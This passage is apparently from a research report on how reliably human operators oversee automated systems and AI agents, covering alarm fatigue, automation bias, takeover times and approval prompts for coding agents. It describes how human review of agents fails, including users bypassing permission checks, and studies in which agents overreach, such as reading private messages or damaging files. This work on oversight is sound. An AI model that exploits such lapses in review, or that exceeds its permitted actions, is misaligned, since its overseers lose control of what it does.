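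Tests against real performance are less common than the estimates. The US nuclear regulator (NRC) published a comparison of estimates from a related method, ASEP, with the results of operators' requalification examinations. On average, ASEP's estimates were off by a factor of two. They were considerably biased for high error probabilities, with little or no bias for low ones. This bias is a problem for AI oversight because an operator's error probability there may be closer to 0.2 than to 0.001.

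### When one error leads to another

Suppose the company in the example adds a second reviewer, who also misses 20% of demands. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, both would miss 4% of the demands shown to them. But the second reviewer may see the first one's verdict and look less carefully. THERP handles this with five levels of dependence. If a person's usual error probability is *p*, the probability that they err after the previous person has erred is:

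| Dependence | Probability of a second error | With *p* = 0.2 | Demands missed by the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 0.20 | 13.6% |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) / 20 | 0.24 | 14.3% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) / 7 | 0.31 | 15.7% |
| High | (1 + *p*) / 2 | 0.60 | 20.8% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 28.0% |

The second reviewer brings the chain within the 15% limit only if dependence is low or zero. The same formulas apply to one person's successive errors. If an operator wrongly dismisses an alert and a similar one arrives a minute later, high dependence would raise the chance of a second wrong dismissal from 20% to 60%. Analysts judge the level of dependence from factors such as how closely the tasks are related, so the table is most useful for showing how much the result depends on that judgement.

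### The customary credit for an operator

Chemical engineers often use a much simpler number. In layers of protection analysis, developed in the 1990s, they multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by each independent safeguard's probability of failure. By custom, they treat an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard that fails one time in ten. This figure covers the sensor, the alarm and the person together.

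Analysts may claim this credit only if the alarm is clear, the response is simple and written down, and the operator is trained and has enough time, often at least ten minutes and in some guidance much longer. The alarm and the operator must also be independent of whatever caused the danger and of any other safeguard in the calculation. If these conditions don't hold, analysts assume that the operator always fails.

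The value is a convention, and the example shows that an AI system could easily fall short of it. The example monitor alone misses 10% of demands, which is the entire failure rate the credit allows. Including the operator's errors brings the chain's failure rate to nearly three times that. The operator's response is also neither simple nor written down, since each alert requires a judgement about what the agent was trying to do.

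### Regaining the controls and regaining understanding

The operator also has to act before the deadline. If *T* is the time an operator needs and *t* is the time available, then

P(too late) = P(*T* > *t*)

The average response time is not enough to predict missed handovers, because the misses come from the slowest responses. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of automated driving in a 2019 meta-analysis and found an average takeover time of roughly 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and less time when the situation was urgent. Conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers, so a distraction that adds a second to the average can add much more to the slowest responses.

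Suppose drivers' response times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. About 8% of drivers would then need more than five seconds, but only 0.3% more than the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows.

Studies usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver first steers or brakes, and a driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting one to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the positions and speeds of the cars. Accuracy about positions improved until scenes lasted about seven to 12 seconds, and accuracy about speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. If the median driver needed eight seconds to understand the traffic, with the same spread as before, a third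 of drivers would still not understand it after ten seconds, even though almost all drivers would have their hands on the wheel.

Whether this matters depends on what the operator has to do. An operator can press a stop button before understanding the problem, which may be enough if the system has a safe state. To correct an agent's command or steer around an obstacle, the operator has to understand the problem first. A designer who has measured only how quickly people reach the controls therefore knows how long a shutdown takes but not how long a useful override takes.

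General models of response time also can't settle what happened in a particular case. Stanton and Baber used two approaches to examine how promptly a signaller intervened in the Ladbroke Grove rail accident in Britain. One, a model of how people deal with alarms, was useful for describing typical response times in emergencies, but not for analysing a specific case in detail.

### Overrides when no alert has sounded

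An operator may also notice a problem that the monitor missed. Let *m* be the monitor's miss probability and *h* the share of flagged demands that the operator stops. If the operator looks at a share *v* of the demands that were not flagged, and stops a share *w* of those, then

P(miss) = 1 − [(1 − *m*)*h* + *m* × *v* × *w*]

In the example, the first term is 0.72, so even an operator who caught every unflagged demand would only reduce the miss probability from 28% to 18%. In practice the reduction would be tiny, because the demand that the monitor misses each shift is one of about 1,950 unflagged runs, and the operator has no time left to look at them. Even with time, an operator using the best threshold for unflagged runs would stop only about 19% of the demands they looked at, because that threshold requires very strong evidence.

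Swain and Guttmann describe the same difficulty in inspectors. They estimate that one person making a daily round has about a 20% chance of finding a given fault within 30 days, because someone who has overlooked it once tends to accept it as normal. An inspector specifically told to check that item has a 99.9% chance of remembering to do so. An alert similarly directs a person to one case.

Drivers have a better chance, because they can see the road whether or not the car warns them, and they started most of the takeovers in the BATON recordings. But UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* describes a simulator experiment in which 72 people had to take over from self-driving cars when necessary. The probability of a collision was 6% with timely warnings and up to 52% without them. These figures come from the summary of a draft paper, but the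 gap is large enough to suggest that designers shouldn't count on unprompted overrides to make up for a monitor's misses.

### Do these methods suit people working with AI?

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, argues that existing methods largely still apply when the automation uses AI. Bye, who works on a nuclear safety research project in Norway, points out that most modern methods start from the person's task. An operator who has to notice an alarm, diagnose a fault and act has much the same job whether or not the automation uses AI. He therefore suspects that AI may add no kinds of failure beyond those that ordinary automation already causes.

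Bye himself raises the questions on which this argument is weakest: whether people can still intervene after a long period of only monitoring, whether their skills will decline, and whether a generation that has never done the work will be able to review it. These problems aren't unique to AI, but they cast doubt on numbers from operators who ran their plants by hand, and Bye offers no test of whether those numbers still hold.

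Research on automated driving tends to keep the structure of human reliability analysis but replace its numbers. Camila Correa-Julian, who led the simulator experiment, built a network of factors that affect takeovers and used the experiment to test it. Heavy traffic increased mental workload and often outweighed the benefit of warnings. A fixed probability that a driver responds to a warning would therefore be wrong in many of the situations where it mattered.

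*Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles* (Cosmin-Spanoche, 2024) extends the analysis to teams. An automated truck may depend on the driving system, a safety driver, a remote operations centre and sometimes another person on board. Cosmin-Spanoche uses event sequence diagrams to follow each transfer of control, and concurrent task analysis to set out what the different team members have to do at the same time. A tree with one monitor and one operator would leave out failures in which the driver and the operations centre each expect the other to act.

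Bye seems right about the structure, but that doesn't justify reusing the values. The least familiar problem is that a person reviewing a software agent may rely on the agent's own summary of its work, whereas a reactor's pressure gauge is separate from the controller it helps people check. If the summary is wrong in the same way as the work, the operator's evidence isn't independent, which breaks an assumption behind Meyer and Kuchar's formula. THERP's levels of dependence were designed for human tasks and give no value for an operator and a language model. If misleading summaries halved the share of flagged demands that the example operator stops, from 80% to 40%, the chain would miss 64% of demands instead of 28%, with no change in the monitor or the operator's skill.

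## How do workload and false alarms change what operators do?

In the event tree, the example operator stopped a fixed 80% of flagged demands and 5% of flagged sound runs. Real operators' error rates change with how busy they are, how rare demands are and what they have learned to expect from the monitor. At least four mechanisms cause these changes, and they don't all increase the same type of error.

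| Mechanism | What the operator does | Error it mainly raises |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time per alert | Answers late, or decides without looking properly | Missed handovers; spurious shutdowns if the system stops itself while waiting |
| Loss of vigilance when demands are rare | Looks less carefully and expects to find nothing | Missed handovers |
| Distrust learned from false alarms | Ignores alerts or answers slowly; double-checks when nothing is wrong | Missed handovers, and some unneeded overrides |
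| Over-trust in a system that is usually right | Takes silence as proof that all is well; follows mistaken alerts | Missed handovers when the monitor is silent; spurious shutdowns when it raises a false alarm |

### When alerts arrive faster than the operator can answer

The example monitor raises about 49 alerts in an eight-hour shift, or 6.1 an hour. An operator who needs ten minutes per alert on average can answer six an hour. If alerts came at even intervals and each took ten minutes, the operator would fall behind by only one alert per shift. But alerts come at random, some take longer than others, and the operator can't save idle minutes from a quiet hour for a busy one. In a simple queueing model, a shift that starts with no alerts waiting ends with about eight unresolved, and the backlog keeps growing if the next shift inherits them.

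Queueing theorists call this model M/M/1. It has one operator, alerts that arrive independently of each other, and handling times that vary widely around their average. Let λ be the number of alerts per hour and μ the number the operator can answer per hour. If λ is smaller than μ, then in the long run

mean time to resolution = 1 / (μ − λ)

P(resolution takes longer than *t*) = e^(−(μ − λ)*t*)

A stricter threshold, which flags 1% of sound runs instead of 2%, cuts alerts to 3.5 an hour. Alerts then take an average of about 24 minutes to resolve, including the ten minutes of work, and about 9% take more than an hour. The monitor misses about 16% of demands instead of 10%, but the operator answers far more of the rest in time.

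The table shows the share of all demands missed if the operator has to intervene within an hour or within half an hour. The figures are for an agent that keeps running while an alert waits and an operator who judges every alert correctly. The top row is an estimate for a shift that starts with no backlog, because the model has no long-run average at that load.

| False-alarm probability | Alerts per hour | Demands the monitor misses | Total missed, one-hour deadline | Total missed, half-hour deadline |
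|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.1 | 10% | about 45% | about 67% |
| 1% | 3.5 | 16% | 23% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 2.2 | 22% | 24% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 40% | 41% | 45% |

Of these four thresholds, the whole chain misses the most demands at the one where the monitor misses the fewest. A shorter deadline also favours a stricter threshold.

The example specification ends a paused run after 30 minutes without an answer, so slow answers cause spurious shutdowns instead of misses. With 1% false alarms, about 29% of alerts would take more than 30 minutes to answer, so up to six of the 20 false alerts in a shift would end a sound run unless the supervisor intervened first.

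These figures depend on the model's assumptions. If every alert took exactly ten minutes, the mean time to resolution at the 1% threshold would be about 17 minutes instead of 24. If one odd folder name set off the monitor on many runs at once, waits would be longer. The model also assumes that the operator keeps working at the same pace, but someone with eight alerts waiting will probably hurry and answer some of them carelessly instead of late. McBride, Rogers and Fisk found in 2011 that people with a heavier workload tended to go along with an automated aid's alerts more often. An operator who does this will stop more sound runs.

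### When there is almost never anything to find

An operator with plenty of time can still miss demands because they are rare. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jumps that were twice as long as usual. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later one. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

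The rarity of targets also affects people who have only just started a task. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that rarity mostly makes people more reluctant to report a target rather than less able to see it. They miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, as a monitor does when its threshold is raised.

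Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped a set of breast X-rays, half of which showed cancer, into the routine work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same X-rays in a laboratory session, where half of all cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Part of this reluctance is rational, because the best threshold rises as demands become rarer. It becomes harmful when a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that the operator should report even slight suspicions. A monitor can help by making demands more common among the cases the operator sees. In the example, demands make up one run in 200 but almost one alert in five.

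### Distrust that spreads from alerts to silence

Joachim Meyer distinguishes two kinds of trust in an alerting system. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is not acting when no alert sounds. In principle, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silent cases in which nothing is wrong. These are about 18% and 99.95% for the example monitor, so the operator should doubt each alert and trust the silence almost completely.

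Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people treat the two separately. Thirty-two students steered a cursor with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds. On half of the trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to report the failure.

One group of students had no aid. The other three groups each had a different voice alert: one was perfect, one was prone to false alarms and one was prone to misses. Both imperfect alerts were right on 60% of trials. The alert prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while the alert prone to misses caught only eight failures but raised no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect. The error rates below are calculated from the published figures on how often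 students agreed with the alert.

| Aid | Failures the students missed | Normal trials reported as failures | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4% | 7% | 3.2 |
| Prone to misses | 4% | 18% | 2.6 |
| Prone to false alarms | 7% | 30% | 2.0 |

Students with no aid had a d′ of 3.0, so the aid prone to false alarms was worse than none. Students using it still responded to 93% of the real alerts, but they also accepted 35% of the false ones, so most of their extra errors were spurious. Students with the aid prone to misses caught 95% of the failures it missed, but they had to watch the gauge themselves, and they reported more failures that weren't there.

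The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students had no reason to check the gauge while the aid was silent. They seem to have checked anyway, since they steered worse during those periods than students with a perfect aid. This is consistent with *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms in that study drew people's eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks. False alarms therefore reduced reliance as well as compliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

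Later experiments did not settle how separate the two effects are. Rice (2009) found that each kind of error reduced both compliance and reliance, although false alarms had the larger effect on compliance and misses had the larger effect on reliance. Dixon and colleagues used aids that made only one kind of error, whereas most real monitors make both.

A later test with 60 students, in which every aid made some errors of both kinds, found the same asymmetry. Students relied on the aid's silence when 95% of its alerts were right but showed no measurable reliance when 75% were right, even though the silence was equally trustworthy in both cases. Making the silence less trustworthy had no effect on compliance with alerts.

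One possible explanation, though probably not the whole one, is that people notice false alarms more than misses. Wickens and Colcombe point out that how much people depend on an aid can change with how obvious its errors are. But the 60 students learned after every trial whether they had been right, which should have made both kinds of error about equally visible.

For the example operator, a false alarm may therefore take up more than ten minutes. When four in five alerts are false, the operator may start checking runs the monitor didn't flag, although they have no time for this and would almost never find anything.

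Distrust can also lead people to skip alerts. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most people responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. If the example operator opened only 18% of alerts, chosen at random, and stopped 80% of the demands among them, the chain would miss 87% of demands. An operator who could tell at a glance which alerts looked serious would miss fewer.

Car drivers who distrust an automated system may switch it off. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* Some described sudden braking for no apparent reason, which may have led drivers to stop using the system for a while. Others took over because the car's driving embarrassed them, upset a passenger or was likely to anger other road users. A log would record all of these as overrides, so a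 high override count doesn't show that the driver often needed to intervene.

### When the system is usually right

A reliable monitor creates a different problem, because operators reasonably trust it and are then unlikely to notice if it gets worse. In the example, an operator who assumes that a run is sound when the monitor raises no alarm will be wrong in about one case in 1,950.

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews research on automation bias in medicine, aviation and defence, and distinguishes two forms of it. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because they take the lack of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong, even when the system couldn't have detected the problem. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Following advice to stop a sound system causes a spurious shutdown. Stein cites flight simulator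 research in which pilots said beforehand that a false alert would not make them shut down an engine, but shut one down when a false alert appeared.

Across several medical experiments, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. In a large study with written cases, an accurate AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model's output did not significantly help. If these effects carried over to practice, a model would have to be accurate in roughly three-quarters of cases or more to improve clinicians' accuracy overall.

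Stein also describes how people come to trust a system after a long run of correct outputs. They learn that checking rarely finds anything, so they check less. His example is a review aid that is right 95% of the time, whose worst failures may come after its users have stopped checking. Adding a second person may not help, since in one experiment teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. For the example company, this would put the second reviewer near the bottom of the earlier table on dependence, where the chain still misses more than 20% of demands.

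Stein presents no new data and is concerned with AI-assisted review of nuclear safety documents, for which there is little direct evidence. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, write more cautiously of "apparent over-reliance". An operator who fails to react when no alarm sounds may have assumed that silence meant nothing was wrong, but may also have been busy, tired, or unable to see the problem even if they had looked. These causes need different remedies, but the log looks the same for all of them.

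### Alarm loads in hospitals, plants and security teams

Drew and colleagues (2014) counted every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive care patients at an American hospital over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, many of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms, and 89% were false.

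Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. On the general ward, 99% of alarms needed no action, compared with 87% in intensive care. Nurses took longer to respond when a patient's monitor had raised more of these non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. They may have learned to distrust the alarms, but nurses on a busy ward may also have had more to do.

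Alarms in process plants often cause problems by arriving together. By a common industry definition, an alarm flood begins when one operator gets ten or more alarms in ten minutes. In the 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators received 275 alarms, or about one every two and a half seconds. Average rates don't show such bursts. If ten of the example agent's alerts arrived at once, the operator wouldn't open the last one for an hour and a half, even on an otherwise quiet day.

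Security teams that watch for computer intrusions report similar problems. The best-known figure comes from the title of a study of security analysts, *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), but the study collected analysts' opinions and did not count alarms. The analysts attributed many alarms to "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects unusual behaviour that has a legitimate explanation, and dismissing the alarm is the right decision.

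A high dismissal rate doesn't prove that operators are fatigued. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined about 157,000 medication alerts shown to doctors in outpatient clinics. The doctors dismissed 53% of them, and reviewers who checked a sample judged about half of those dismissals appropriate. To estimate an operator's miss probability, researchers need to know which dismissed alerts were real.

### Approval prompts for AI agents

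Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. The type of action usually triggers the prompt, whether or not anything looks wrong, so nearly all prompts concern harmless actions. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warned of "approval fatigue" and reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

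These figures alone don't show that users were careless. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they don't approve everything, but people may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the example operator stopped only 13.6% of flagged demands, the chain would miss 88% of all demands.

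That comparison is harsh on the example operator, who sees about 49 alerts in a shift, almost a fifth of them real. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline over a session, because testers who clicked through quickly would have reached 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

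The results also show that a tired second reviewer adds little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check let through. If they had reviewed everything the check approved, the share of dangerous commands missed would have dropped from 11.0% to 10.4%. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that an 11% miss rate remains.

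Anthropic published no figure for how often its testers refused safe commands. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both misses and false alarms. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the task, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the needed actions. Their miss probability was about 40% and their false-alarm probability about 6%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

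Fewer prompts did not lead to closer review. A second group saw only ten prompts, seven of them for overreach, because a model had approved the rest. They approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18. A third group set their own rules in advance and got about 11 prompts each. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, although this figure covers only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about.

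The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is probably too short to show much fatigue. Some of the approvals counted as misses may also have been real consent. For example, 88% of those who approved every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Excluding that action lowers the group's miss probability to about 32%.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to report this than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people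 had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

The survey can't show how many of these approvals were mistakes, and people may misreport their habits. But it does suggest that agents can reduce developers' workload and still be demanding to supervise. Half of the developers both said that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. Permissions that an agent learned from such approvals would not reflect its user's trust.

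Some users avoid prompts. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Prompts have a miss probability of 100% for actions that never trigger them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because the reports cover only failures and not the times automatic approval did no harm, they cannot be used to estimate a miss probability.

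Experienced users may partly make up for this by watching the agent. According to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from answering prompts to stepping in when something looks wrong. This could catch more demands than reflexive approval, but the figures don't show whether it does, because an interruption may only redirect the agent's work.

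### Estimating workload as it changes

If an operator's error rate rises and falls during a shift, a system could in principle estimate it and adjust. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for nuclear control rooms. It tracks the state of the plant and the operator's actions on screen. One component uses a psychological model called ACT-R to simulate how a person would think through the next steps, and predicts how long the person will take and where they might get confused. Another uses a language model to assess factors such as time pressure and complexity and to calculate the probability of human error. A "safety gate" combines the results, and if the risk is too high, the AI system may only make suggestions, which a person has to approve.

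Xiao and colleagues report that in a realistic simulator the system could predict when a control-room display was about to overload the operator. This goes beyond methods such as SPAR-H, which usually adjust an error probability once, before the work begins. But the system simulates the thinking of a model operator, and the real one may have slept badly or know the plant unusually well. The system's probabilities would also need checking against real errors.

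The gate could also make an overload worse. It requires human approval when the predicted risk is high, and a heavy workload raises that prediction, so an operator who is already falling behind would get more decisions to make.

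## Which alert designs reduce errors?

Designers can change how an alert looks, when it arrives, how many other alerts arrive with it and who receives it. Few of these changes have reduced both missed and spurious handovers in experiments, and many studies measured only one of the two.

### Graded alerts

A yes-or-no alert looks the same whether the monitor's score was just above the threshold or far above it. A graded alert has more than one threshold, so the operator can see how likely a demand is. In the running example, designers could show a red alarm for scores that only 0.1% of sound runs exceed, and an amber warning for the other alerts. Of the 49 alerts in a shift, eight would be red, six of them real, and 41 would be amber, three of them real. An operator who opened the red ones first would reach six of the nine flagged demands within 80 minutes of work.

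In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested graded alerts on 44 students. The students did arithmetic while an automatic check reported on 100 containers of a chemical, 30% of them faulty. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, based only on the alert. Each of the three alarm systems had a d′ of 1.7 and raised 68 alerts, 43% of them real. The error counts below are calculated from the students' responses and the share of alerts of each colour that were real.

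| Alert colours | Alerts the students acted on | Unneeded repairs | Real alerts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 38 of 68 | about 22 | about 13 |
| Red and yellow | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | about 10 | about 12 |
| Red, amber and yellow | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | about 9 | about 9 |

Both graded systems significantly reduced unneeded repairs, but the differences in misses were not significant. With about 15 students per group, the study could have been too small to detect a modest reduction in misses.

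In the two-colour system, only 29% of yellow warnings were real. The students lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm, so they were right to ignore most of these warnings. Ignoring them would be a mistake if a miss were ten times as bad. Yellow warnings also included about half of the faulty containers, so operators who learn to treat yellow as "probably nothing" could miss more demands than they would with a single colour.

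A stricter yes-or-no alarm may work as well as a graded one. *Do we really need more stages?* compared several alert systems against a yes-or-no alarm with a low threshold. Only the three-colour system and a yes-or-no alarm with a higher threshold improved the combined sensitivity of person and machine. The stricter alarm also led to the fewest misses overall, even though the alarm itself missed more faults, likely because people act on more of the alarms when fewer are false.

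### Removing, grouping and ranking alarms

Process plants have long had rules for limiting alarms. The best known are ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their targets, which include the following:

| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
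|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms still active after about a day | Fewer than 5 (ISA-18.2) or 10 (EEMUA 191) | More than 20 |
| Alarms by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure |

These figures come from the 2016 version of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191. A fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has since replaced the third.

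The target of one alarm per ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. The example operator gets almost exactly one alert per ten minutes and still falls far behind, because that average leaves no spare time.

*How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, an article in Chemical Processing, concludes that the official targets for plant operators are conservative. In the experiments it describes, professionals and students performed about equally well at ten alarms per ten minutes, and at a higher rate the professionals were about twice as fast as the students. But a plant alarm often has a known response, whereas someone checking an AI agent may have to read a long log before deciding what to do.

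To reach the targets, the IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with "bad actors", alarms that repeat frequently and unnecessarily. If alarm rates remain too high, a team reviews every alarm and sets its priority. The team can estimate the effect of the proposed changes by applying them to the past month's or year's alarms. Doing the same for an AI monitor would show how many real demands the operator would no longer see, if someone had recorded which alerts were real.

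Removing an alarm that never requires action reduces interruptions without adding misses, but removing one that is usually false adds misses because it is sometimes real. Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a limited time. They then won't notice a demand that only this alarm would reveal until the alarm returns.

Grouping combines alarms that share a cause into one alert. If one unusual folder name sets off the example monitor on 20 runs, grouping could save the operator more than three hours. But if one of those runs has a real problem, the operator may dismiss it with the others.

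Security teams face many more alerts. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a system that groups similar alerts by the command that started the suspicious program. Tested on tens of millions of customers' alerts, it reports a six-fold improvement in the signal-to-noise ratio with no loss of triage performance. A similar improvement would cut the example monitor's 40 false alerts per shift to about seven, if the filter kept every real alert. Such a filter cannot reduce the monitor's misses and may add to them.

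### Earlier warnings and takeover requests

An earlier warning helps the slowest people most. With the response times assumed above, about 8% of drivers would need more than five seconds to take over, but only 2% would need more than seven. In a driving simulator, Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002) found that an early warning reduced rear-end collisions by 81% compared with no warning, while a late one reduced them by 50%.

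The drawback of earlier alerts is that the monitor has weaker evidence. In the BATON recordings, requiring alerts three seconds before a takeover more than halved the share of takeovers that the best monitor detected at the same false-alarm rate.

Measuring only reaction time can make a late warning look better than an early one. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers five or seven seconds to take over from an automated car. Those with five seconds reacted faster but generally drove worse.

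The form of the request also matters, because a driver looking at a phone may not see a light on the dashboard. The 2019 meta-analysis of takeover studies found that drivers responded faster to sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. Cun, Fan and colleagues point out in *Optimizing Multimodal Alarm Design for Attention Allocation in Discrete Monitoring Tasks* that emergencies can overload both sight and hearing, which is a reason to add touch.

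Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2017) had 24 people take over from an automated car approaching a stationary vehicle. The request to take over came as a sound, a vibration in the seat or both. Drivers touched the wheel sooner with both than with vibration alone, but they didn't brake or change lane significantly sooner. Some requests came from the left or right side of the seat, but almost everyone passed the vehicle on the left regardless of the side. Most hadn't noticed that the requests had a direction.

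Sound and vibration can therefore prevent misses that happen because the driver didn't notice the request, but they may do little for a driver who doesn't yet understand the traffic. Every request in the experiment was necessary, so it gives no evidence about unneeded takeovers. A more insistent signal might well increase them if the car often issues requests when no takeover is needed.

### Showing the evidence

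An alert can include its reasons so that the operator can check them, but an explanation can persuade people without helping them judge. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. If operators accept more of an AI monitor's mistakes, they will miss more problems after a wrong "all clear" and make more spurious interventions after a wrong alert.

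Too much detail can also hide mistakes. In experiments with 3,800 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that showing how a model worked made people worse at noticing and correcting its large errors. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports a related problem in computer security, where triage was worse than with the baseline display when the signals meant to guide trust did not fit the decision.

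Evidence of what an action does may help reviewers more than an argument for approving or blocking it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, a system that runs an AI agent's command in an isolated copy of its workspace before anyone approves it. Caper then gives the reviewer a short report of what happened, such as which files changed and whether the command tried to contact another computer. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the workspace and sends the agent the reason.

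The report helps the reviewer because the text of a command may not reveal its effect. "make clean" might delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another. The researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroyed a file, and paired each with a "safe twin" that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. With the report, the reviewer blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Without it, the same reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

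With the report, those rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.3, close to that of the invented monitor. The false-alarm rate is uncertain, since one blocked twin in 102 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. On a separate set of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, harmful outcomes fell from 19.7% with no approval to 6.7% with Caper. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely, 48.6% instead of 57.4%, because it more often declined or stopped to ask.

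The reviewer in these tests was a language model, so the results don't show how much the report would help a person. It might help a good deal, because many reports of damaged files involved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect. But a weaker model with the same evidence blocked far fewer safe twins (4.9% instead of 53.9%), while harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The rise is only eight tasks and may be chance, or it may be that a less capable reviewer takes a tidy report as reassurance. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the system, and a tool could behave well during the trial run and cause harm later.

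### Giving limited reviewers the right cases

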